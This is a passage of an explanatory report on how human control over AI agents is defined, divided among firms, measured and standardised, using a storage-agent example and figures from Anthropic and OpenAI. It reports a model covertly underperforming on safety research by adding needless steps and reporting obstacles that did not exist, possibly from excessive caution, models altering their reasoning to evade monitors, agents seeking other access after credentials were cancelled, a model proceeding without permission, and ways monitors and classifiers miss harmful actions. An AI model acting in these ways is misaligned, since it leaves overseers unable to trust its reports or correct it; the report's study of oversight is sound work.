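- At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take over.
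- At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent makes contact only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential action.
- At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent can do. The developer of a very capable agent can still make it wait for permission at every step. A third scale, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, describes how people and machines divide a task. Its five levels are machine-assisted, human as primary, machine as primary, human supervisor and machine only.

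The storage company could set up the same agent in several ways, with the same model and tools each time.

| How the agent works | ISO/IEC | Feng and colleagues | Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| It suggests deletions, and the engineer carries them out. | Heteronomous | Level 1 | Machine-assisted |
| The engineer edits its plan. It then works alone but waits for consent before permanent deletions. | Heteronomous, and automated between approvals | Level 2 while planning, level 4 afterwards | Machine as primary, or human supervisor |
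| It announces each deletion and goes ahead after ten minutes unless the engineer objects. | Heteronomous and automated | Between levels 4 and 5 | Human supervisor |
| It works alone overnight. The engineer can read the log and shut it down. | Heteronomous, at about the fifth level of automation | Level 5 | Human supervisor if somebody is watching, otherwise machine only |

All four arrangements fall on the same side of ISO/IEC's distinction between autonomy and heteronomy, although the chance of losing the accounts differs greatly between them. ISO/IEC's levels of automation separate them better. Feng and colleagues' scale captures more of the difference in the engineer's role, but a single run can pass through several levels, and the scale has no obvious place for the ten-minute objection window. At level 4 the agent waits for consent before a consequential action, and at level 5 the user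 can only influence the work by shutting everything down. Neither level describes an engineer who can veto single deletions but whose silence counts as permission. On Oak Ridge's scale, the overnight agent could be placed a step higher simply because the engineer is asleep.

Two agents at the same level may behave very differently. A level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. One storage agent might ask before deleting any backup, while another might ask only about files someone had opened recently. Feng and colleagues also note that a level 4 agent can be about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only a quick click of approval.

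The same names also refer to different levels on different scales. On a scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, the AI system is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. Feng and colleagues use the names for the user, who is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. A company that ordered a "level 3" agent could therefore expect an equal partner and receive one that takes the lead and occasionally asks for advice.

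Other scales grade what a system can do. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) has separate levels for supervision and capability, and the capability levels depend on properties such as whether a system can adapt, cooperate with others or modify itself. Adding an approval step to the storage agent would lower its level on Feng and colleagues' scale but leave its capability level unchanged. Similarly, an agent could be in a high tier of OpenAI's scheme for loss of control while its user kept it at Feng and colleagues' level 1.

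Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. A developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the certifier would run its own tests. In the simplest version, the certifier first gives the agent tasks without help. If the agent reaches a target score, it is at level 5. If not, the certifier adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the score.

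This test could give a misleading result for an unskilled agent. For example, a storage agent that never asks permission and deletes the wrong files would fail the first round. The certifier might then place it at level 3 because it needs advice to do well, even though it would act entirely alone in use. The test partly measures skill, although the scale was meant to separate skill from autonomy. A certificate would also need renewal whenever the agent's tools, model or surroundings changed, which could be often.

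Better wording would solve much of this. TrustX's framework already uses Feng and colleagues' levels to grade the agents that companies build for their own use, so a scale can be adopted by people other than its inventors. A standard could go further and replace the single number with a list. For each kind of action, the supplier would state whether the agent waits for consent, announces what it will do and allows time to object, or acts without doing either. Two assessors could check the list against the software and would probably agree.

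Suppliers, however, may not want to be so exact. Feng and colleagues observe that companies promote autonomy as a major advance, but also suggest testing some parts of level 4 and 5 agents more rigorously. TrustX's framework likewise calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises. A supplier would then have reason to advertise a high level and apply for a certificate at a low one. The choice of scale also affects who has to comply. Rules based on capability would apply mainly to the model's developer, whereas rules based on the user's role would apply to the firm that designs the product and the company that configures it.

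### Several firms, one agent

ISO/IEC's vocabulary lists roles around an AI system, including providers, producers, customers and partners. Like the separate duties in EU law, these distinctions help assign responsibility, but they don't show who could have saved the accounts.

Suppose the storage agent's model runs on its developer's servers and the agent software runs on the software provider's. The details would depend on their contracts, but a typical division might look like this.

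| Party | What it can see | What it can limit | How it can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text going into and out of the model, if its privacy terms allow | What the model tends to do or refuse, through training | Cut off access to the model |
| Agent provider | Requests to use tools, and the results | Which tools the agent has and which actions need approval | Pause or end the run |
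| Storage company | Its files, its storage logs and the business reasons for keeping them | Credentials, recovery periods and the tasks it gives to agents | Cancel the credentials |
| Engineer | Whatever the software displays | The instruction, and perhaps the plan | Press the stop button, if the software has one |

No party has all the information it would need. The model developer might notice a request to delete 41 backup folders but would not know that one held the only copy of the accounts. The company could find that out but might not see why the model chose that folder. The agent provider sees the request and decides how to present it to the engineer, which largely determines whether the engineer spots the danger.

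Their ways of stopping the agent also differ. If the developer cuts off the model, the agent can't choose any new actions, but the shutdown may not leave things in a safe state. If the company cancels the agent's credentials, it protects its files even if the model keeps running, but the agent may then look for another way in, as several models did in the incidents of 2026. The engineer is probably the first person to notice a problem, but can use only the controls the other parties have provided. At Feng and colleagues' level 3, for example, the software may let the engineer pause the agent but not take over.

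Human control weakens when one agent gives work to another. Suppose the storage agent asks another firm's agent to look for duplicate files. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI", so the storage agent would be the second agent's user and could also be its approver. A level 4 rating for the second agent would therefore not guarantee that a person approved its actions.

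The engineer might not know that the second agent exists. If the second agent wrongly reports the accounts as a duplicate and the storage agent deletes them, each firm's log could show its own agent doing what it was asked. The second agent may also keep running after the storage agent is stopped, if it has its own credentials and is still working through the folders. To stop the whole chain, the storage agent's software would have to pass on the stop signal, and every other firm's software would have to accept it from a customer the firm might never have dealt with.

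Feng and colleagues think certificates could help developers predict how another firm's agent will behave. They warn that a system made up entirely of level 5 agents might be difficult to steer, debug or audit because the agents communicate so little. Stix and colleagues recommend checking before deployment for failures that could spread through connected systems. The topics for further research in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) include how groups of agents affect people's control.

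Models with downloadable weights shift control towards whoever runs them. If the storage company downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer normally can't see what the agent is doing or cut it off. The developer also can't recall the copy if it later discovers a dangerous flaw. The company gains privacy and a more direct way to stop the model, but it has to supply its own monitoring. It could also retrain the model and weaken the developer's safeguards, perhaps by accident. The company could still have a mechanism like OpenAI's Control Room, but would have to build it into the software that runs its copy.

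A good contract could settle many of these questions for the storage agent. It could name the firm that must keep each log, the firm that must hold a deletion until someone consents, and the people who can stop a run at any hour. For a chain of agents, it could require each one to identify the person or company it ultimately works for and to pass on any order to stop. A common standard could supply such terms to firms that have never negotiated with one another, and could set different requirements for hosted and downloadable models.

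The firms would still want different things from those terms. A model developer can detect more misuse if it reads its customers' data, but the storage company may have good reasons to keep its accounts private. An agent provider may prefer not to reveal how its software works to a rival whose agent is next in the chain. Whichever firm has the power to stop a run may get the blame for not using it, or for halting a customer's business over a false alarm. A requirement that every model developer be able to shut down its models would rule out most downloadable ones, however it was worded.

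## Can anyone measure whether human control works?

Even if the firms behind the storage agent signed a contract that settled who keeps the logs, who holds back deletions and who can stop a run, an assessor would still have to find out whether the arrangement worked. Some of that is fairly easy to test, such as how quickly a stop mechanism cuts off a model. It is much harder to test whether a tired engineer would notice the one deletion that should be stopped.

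Policies have often required human oversight without testing whether it works. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Some evidence of that kind now exists for AI agents.

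### Planting a dangerous request

The easiest thing to count is how often people approve an agent's requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't show that users are careless. If 2 of the storage agent's 1,000 daily actions were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them. The same Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although plans may also need changing more often.

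Measuring what people miss requires knowing in advance which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester clicked. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring.

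Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. In a sample of that size, chance would shift the figure by only about two percentage points either way. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the later figure may also include a larger share of testers who click quickly, since they get through more requests.

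Anthropic tested auto mode, a classifier that checks an agent's actions in place of a person, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16. People tended to miss the same commands as the software, so assessors have to test two safeguards together to learn how well they work in combination.

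The testers had no code or job of their own at stake, so they may have cared less than an engineer who looks after a company's accounts. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. A standard would need to measure how often people refuse harmless requests as well as the catch rate, because a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%.

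Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large for chance to explain, and the design is simple enough for others to repeat. But it tests only one kind of approval step, a long stream of short technical requests. An engineer who reviewed three plans a day might do much better.

### What people do at work

Many people stop reviewing every action once they have the choice. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off permission checks at some point or waived approval for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

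Experience seems to push people the same way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. The share passes 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises the same Anthropic data. But the interruption rate also rises, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may have moved from being in the loop to on the loop. They may also give the agent harder tasks that go wrong more often. The interruption rate doesn't show whether people stepped in at the right moments.

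Anthropic has also tried to measure harm directly. It had a model grade how much damage was done in each of a set of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

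### The arithmetic of approval

Even a much better reviewer than Anthropic's testers would struggle with the storage agent. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 actions take 8.3 hours to review. Suppose that 2 of the actions are harmful, and that the engineer catches 80% of harmful actions but also objects to 5% of harmless ones. An average day then looks like this:

- Real alarms: 2 × 0.80 = 1.6
- False alarms: 998 × 0.05 = 49.9
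- Harmful actions that get through: 2 × 0.20 = 0.4

Only about 1.6 of some 51 alarms, or 3%, are real. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1, so even a 5% error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. An engineer who learns that 97 out of 100 objections were pointless will probably start to object less. Meanwhile, a harmful action gets through every two and a half days on average.

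If only the 50 irreversible actions need approval, and both harmful actions are among them, the review takes 25 minutes. False alarms fall to 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 a day, so 1.6 of the 4 daily alarms, or 40%, are real, and the engineer has much more reason to take each one seriously.

With the shorter list, 0.4 harmful actions a day still get through, because having fewer requests does not by itself improve the engineer's judgment. But the engineer could now spend five minutes on each request, check whether another copy of the files exists, and finish in just over four hours. If this raised the catch rate to 95%, one harmful action would get through every ten days.

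This result depends on the software sorting the actions correctly. If it wrongly labels one of the two harmful actions as reversible, the engineer never sees that action. An assessor therefore has to test the sorting rule as well as the engineer. The result also depends heavily on the assumed 80% catch rate. At the 13.6% that Anthropic measured, the engineer would catch about 1.4 of the 10 harmful actions in a five-day week and miss about 8.6.

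### Software that checks the agent

Developers increasingly leave the checking to software, which does not get tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes tests of an earlier version of the auto mode classifier, which examines the user's instructions and the agent's proposed action. A quick first pass blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second pass rechecks what the first one blocked.

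Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. With the second pass, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. Applied to the storage agent's day, the rates give these averages:

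| Who checks | Real alarms | False alarms | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, all 1,000 actions (assumed rates) | 1.6 | 49.9 | 0.4 |
| Engineer, 50 irreversible actions (assumed rates) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Classifier, first pass only | 1.9 | 84.8 | 0.1 |
| Classifier, both passes | 1.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |

A standard that limited only misses would favour using the first pass alone, which the company would probably switch off within a week. The 17% figure is also uncertain. It represents about 9 cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic kept the sample small because it needed real cases, which are rare.

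In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. Engineers could make the same mistake, as could two assessors without a shared definition of approval. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems personally.

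Developers can also tune a classifier to the test. To guard against this, Apollo Research gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and kept another set secret. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the secret attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. A common test would also need secret cases and someone trustworthy to keep them.

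### What OpenAI's monitors missed

A classifier that checks one action at a time may miss a problem that builds up over a long run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and began monitoring whole runs.

In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed a failure that was harder to see. When GPT-6 Astra worked on AI safety research, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of these sessions as misalignment, according to a company finding quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers noticed the problem because the work went badly. One project stalled for days and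 then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with technically identical code. The names, comments and documentation presented one version as safety research and the other as AI capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

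The six-point gap shrank to 5 points when OpenAI left out open refusals, and to 4.7 when it also left out runs in which the model's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. A monitor that searched for such decisions would have found very little of the problem. The gap fell to 0.75 points only after OpenAI removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt. But such doubts appeared in 7.9% of safety-related tasks in employees' daily use, according to figures thezvi also quotes. A monitor that raised an alarm at each one might give its reviewers more false alarms than they could handle, much like the engineer with 1,000 requests.

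IT之家 reports that OpenAI found no sign of a strategy to hinder safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it has not established the cause. The motive matters less to an overseer than Astra's failure to report the shortfall, since nobody can correct a shortfall they don't know about. A single result would not have revealed it either, because Astra left about 84% of the grading items incomplete even in the capabilities version, so a poor result on a safety task looked like an ordinary failure. OpenAI needed matched tasks and an average over many runs to see the difference.

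The written reasoning that many monitors depend on may also be getting less reliable. OpenAI tested whether its models could alter this reasoning when instructed to, using more than 13,000 tasks for Astra. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, for reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. OpenAI says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

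In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra also produced about half as many serious warnings as Sol. That is encouraging, but it could mean either that Astra behaves better or that the monitors catch less of what it does. To find out which, an assessor would have to plant known failures and count how many the monitors catch, as Anthropic's vendor did with people.

### How many clean trials are enough?

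Stop mechanisms are easier to test, because software can repeat a test thousands of times, but the assessor first has to decide what counts as success. A test that timed only the alert would have recorded a success in OpenAI's incident of September 20. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the alert came after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours.

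Suppose that success means bringing the agent to a safe state within a minute of someone pressing stop. If each attempt fails with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The assessor wants the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

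A hundred trials without a failure thus show only that the mechanism fails less than about 3% of the time. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the assessor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is one failure. This is feasible for OpenAI's Control Room, which takes up to 35 seconds to stop a job, so 30,000 stops would take up to about 12 days. The same target is unrealistic for human reviewers. Planting 30,000 dangerous requests, one per person, would require a study 28 times the size of Anthropic's, and the testers in that study failed far more often than once in 10,000.

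Whether one failure in 10,000 is acceptable depends on how many people rely on the mechanism. On average, a company that stops its agent once a week would see one failure in 192 years, while a provider with 10,000 such customers would see one every week.

The trials also have to differ from one another. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios containing hostile text meant to turn an agent against its user. The testers ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Ten runs of one scenario have a lot in common, so these were not 720 independent trials. If they were, the failure rate would be below about 0.4%, but counting only the 72 scenarios gives a limit of about 4%. Even with permission checks off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models, so the test could hardly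 show how much protection auto mode added.

### When a result no longer applies

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble later use. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) shows how much compliance can change with the conditions. The experiment asked twelve models to recommend a supplier to a simulated company. Their instructions included a regulation that covered purchases over $1,000 and favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. Across conditions, the models' compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%.

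Gemini 3 Flash followed the regulation every time when its instructions stated it as a firm requirement, but only 34% of the time when they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine small. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time in both conditions. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of how they trained the models predicted how a model would behave. The storage company could therefore test its agent thoroughly and still make it less compliant later by adding a sentence about costs to its instructions.

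Replacing the model can have the same effect. A company that tested Sol for covert underperformance would have found almost none, but that result would no longer have held after an upgrade to Astra. If the supplier updates its model every few weeks, an assessor may never finish testing one version before the next arrives.

Test results for controls outside the model should stay valid for longer. Credentials that do not permit permanent deletion will block it whichever model makes the request, so the company would mainly have to retest them after changing its storage system or permissions. This is a practical argument for building a standard around such limits first.

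Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research considered its own tests of Astra weak evidence for this reason, according to the news site Transformer. The problem seems to be worse with Astra's successor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing evaluations. Tests can still provide good evidence of a problem. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, after internal tests showed that it sometimes carried on without asking for permission. But a clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the model may have known it was being tested.

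### Setting standards before the measures are perfect

Many researchers agree on these difficulties. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a statement of research priorities that followed a meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It concludes that current tests cannot show that a model lacks a given harmful ability or behaviour. A model could behave worse than anything testers have found.

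They also point out that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems without having verified the overseers. Agents that keep information between sessions can also drift in their behaviour after an assessor has approved them, even if nobody updates the model. Bengio and colleagues recommend monitoring for drift independently of the agent. Their research priorities include tests that models cannot distinguish from real use and better ways to verify AI overseers. They would like numerical safety limits like those engineers give for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but current methods cannot produce them for the behaviour of the leading models.

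Other fields, though, set safety requirements before they had perfect measures. The United States began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, decades before regulators set numerical targets for catastrophic failures. In 1938 it began requiring drug makers to show that new drugs were safe, but it did not require proof that they worked until 1962. Even now, if none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, regulators can conclude only, by the rule of three, that it probably affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. They approve drugs on such evidence and continue to collect reports of side effects afterwards.

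The comparison with drugs supports starting with a modest standard, but an agent, unlike a drug, can change after approval and may notice that it is being tested. Its certificate would need renewal after each significant change, so it would have to specify exactly what the assessor tested. Bengio and colleagues already ask evaluators to record the system version, the environment, the task and the criteria for success. With those details, plus catch rates and false alarms from tests with planted requests, a buyer could at least compare two agents before anyone had agreed on a pass mark.

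Aviation also improved its measures by learning from accidents, which depends on people reporting them. Bengio and colleagues want AI companies and governments to share incident reports, much as rival aircraft manufacturers pool their accident data.

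## Do companies gain or lose by agreeing on a common standard?

Rival aircraft manufacturers have reason to share accident data because a crash frightens everyone's customers. AI companies have a similar interest in avoiding disasters, but controls cost money, and a company that pays for them may lose business to one that doesn't. A company is therefore more likely to gain from a common standard if its competitors follow it too.

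### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, offers some simple models. Suppose two firms sell storage agents, and each must decide whether to adopt a standard for controlling them. The invented scores below show how well each firm does, with the first firm's score listed first.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only the first firm adopts | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
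| Only the second firm adopts | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Neither adopts | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm whose rival adopts the standard scores 3 if it also adopts and 4 if it skips the costly controls. If the rival skips them, the firm scores 0 by adopting and 1 by skipping. Skipping is better either way, so both firms skip and score 1, although both would prefer 3. Promising to adopt won't help much, because each firm gains by breaking its promise. But if a regulator or a large customer imposed a penalty of more than 1 point for skipping, adopting would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A reward of more than 1 point for adopting would have the same effect.

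Firms that compete for years can also discipline each other. Suppose each adopts the standard until the other cheats, and then abandons it for good. A cheat scores 4 this year and 1 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. If a firm values next year's score at a fraction d of this year's, honesty pays when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/3. Most businesses care about next year at least that much. But the calculation assumes that firms notice cheating within a year and that a year's lead doesn't settle the competition. A developer that expects AI to start improving itself might doubt the second assumption.

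In the assurance game, a firm does best by adopting if its rival adopts too, perhaps because customers buy more agents when they trust the whole market. Adopting alone still gives a firm its lowest score. If the rival adopts with probability q, a firm scores 4q on average by adopting and 3q + 2(1 − q) by waiting, so it should adopt only if q is above 2/3. Two firms that both want the standard could therefore wait for each other indefinitely. Good evidence of what the other will do, such as a public commitment that outsiders can check, would let them both adopt without a penalty for waiting.

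In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that firms adopt a new standard if they know that they all prefer it, because an early mover can count on the others to follow. If they are unsure of one another's preferences, they can get stuck with the old arrangement even when everyone would gain from leaving it. Talking to one another solves this problem when their preferences agree but can make it worse when they differ.

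Firms do have different preferences when each wants its own standard to win. If both use the first firm's standard, the first scores 3 and the second scores 2. If both use the second firm's, the scores are reversed. If each insists on its own, both score 0. A firm that can't predict its rival's choice is indifferent between the standards when 3q = 2(1 − q), where q is the chance that the rival gives in. This makes q 0.4, so when both firms are indifferent, each insists on its own standard 60% of the time. They then match only 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time and score 1.2 each on average, less than the 2 a firm gets when both use its rival's standard.

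Companies therefore need a way to choose a standard, such as a committee, a neutral owner or a dominant customer. Farrell and Saloner's *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988) compared committees with markets in which one firm moves first and hopes that others follow. In their model, committees were slower but more likely to produce agreement, and they did better overall even after allowing for the delay. A mixture, in which firms negotiated but could also act alone, did better still.

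### The calls to slow down

The companies' calls in 2026 to slow AI development are some evidence of which game they are in. On July 28, employees of leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by a later count (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

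Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but the pressure fits an assurance game equally well, since a firm that adopts alone scores 0 in both. In January, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, and he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. His answer also fits both games, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma would still prefer a pause by everyone to a pause by nobody. Telling the two games apart requires seeing what a company does once it expects its rivals to act.

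In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access much like an employee's. OpenAI then made the same commitment, as an assurance game predicts. But according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither company has given the evaluators everything it promised. A prisoner's dilemma would predict this, though the cause could also be caution about secrets.

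Slower development, which is a much greater sacrifice, did not spread so easily. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted in September that none of the companies had named a model it would delay. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. A company that expected to score 0 by moving alone would not have done that, so a company probably loses less from a modest step than it does in the games, at least if it is near the front.

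Amodei suggests that such steps can help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Those companies then took more interest in the practice. In a prisoner's dilemma, the recruiting advantage would be a reward for adopting the practice. The effect may well be real, but the evidence is one executive's recollection. The effect also did not stop Anthropic in February from weakening its commitment to pause, on the grounds that competitors might carry on.

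A standard for storage agents would cost its adopters far less than a slowdown, which delays the product itself. Parts of it would benefit a firm whatever other firms did. For example, a supplier that blocks permanent deletion by default protects its own customers from losing their files. Constant monitoring looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because it is expensive and buyers can't easily judge its quality. Passing a stop order from one firm's agent to another's is an assurance problem, because the feature is useless unless both firms support it. Firms could also disagree over what counts as an approval step, because a firm that already uses a ten-minute objection window would want the standard to accept it.

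The leading developers disagree in this way over who should set their rules. In July, Constantin (2026) found in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted independent testing and a US-led body. Exame's *Chefes da OpenAI, Anthropic e DeepMind pedem regulação urgente da IA* (2026) describes how their designs differed. Amodei proposed a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block unsafe models from the start. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body, like the one that polices Wall Street brokers, with voluntary reviews at first. Altman proposed an international forum more like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each would probably accept another's design rather than have no body at all, but none has yet given way.

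### Why agents share a plug but not a brake

AI companies have agreed on how agents connect to tools. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for these connections, in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support for it in April. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had newly founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the non-profit Linux Foundation. At that time, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, the programs that make tools available to agents.

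Much of this speed comes from how many connectors a common protocol saves. Without one, six agent products and 500 tools need up to 3,000 separate connectors. With one, each product and each tool needs a single connector, or 506 in all. A tool maker that adopts MCP can reach every compatible agent at once, and an agent maker gains every compatible tool. A company that adopts it too early loses little, because it can keep its old connectors. Mistakes also show up immediately, since a connection that breaks the protocol's rules usually fails.

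A conflict was still possible because OpenAI and Google were adopting a rival's design. The growing number of tools made this worthwhile for them, and the foundation reduced the risk that Anthropic would later change the protocol in its own favor. In the game, a neutral owner narrows the gap between the firm that scores 3 and the firm that scores 2.

Companies get no such immediate reward from control. If the storage agent's approval step works badly, the agent still connects, moves files and cuts the bill, and the company may not notice the fault until an auditor asks for the old accounts. Control also benefits outsiders who never paid for it, such as the organisations that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attacked during tests.

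MCP's 2025 specifications set exact rules for messages but only recommend that a person be able to refuse a tool request, and they state that the protocol cannot enforce this. They also let a tool maker label a tool as destructive, but only as a hint. Two firms could agree that an agent must wait for consent before using any tool with that label. They would still need to verify that tool makers label honestly and that agents wait. But a rule built into a protocol already in wide use would be much easier to adopt than a separate one.

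### Secrets and lawsuits

Agreeing on a test can mean revealing how a product works. An assessor who plants dangerous requests learns what a monitor misses, and that information would be useful to competitors as well as attackers. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists trade secrets among the problems for companies considering a joint slowdown. A common test is still possible, since an independent assessor could publish the catch rate and keep the missed cases private. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's difficulties with evaluators suggest that giving access is awkward even for willing companies.

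Legal liability could make controls pay for themselves. Suppose monitoring costs $2 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 2%. The monitoring prevents $3 million of expected harm a year, so a supplier that had to pay for all the harm would buy it. If contracts with customers capped the supplier's share at half, the supplier would save only $1.5 million and might skip the monitoring, even though it prevents more harm than it costs. Liability also works poorly for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company owns.

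David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks liability and customers already provide much of the discipline that regulators would. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without asking for permission. In effect, he denies that their two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Europe will offer some evidence on liability after strict product rules start there on December 9, 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under these rules, an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The rules would do little for the storage company, however, because they compensate individuals and exclude data used for professional purposes.

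A common standard could also attract or deter companies through its effect on lawsuits. Meeting it could help a firm argue that it took reasonable care, while missing a requirement would help whoever is suing the firm. If compliance brought complete protection from liability, firms would have good reason to press for a weak standard. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei opposes such protection and wants regulation on top of liability. Keeping liability would press firms to do more than the standard requires, but it would also remove one of the strongest commercial reasons to adopt it.

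### When cooperation becomes collusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms, according to the legal website Lawfare. But courts condemn a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, without considering the justification. A joint pause in releasing models could look like an agreement to restrict output.

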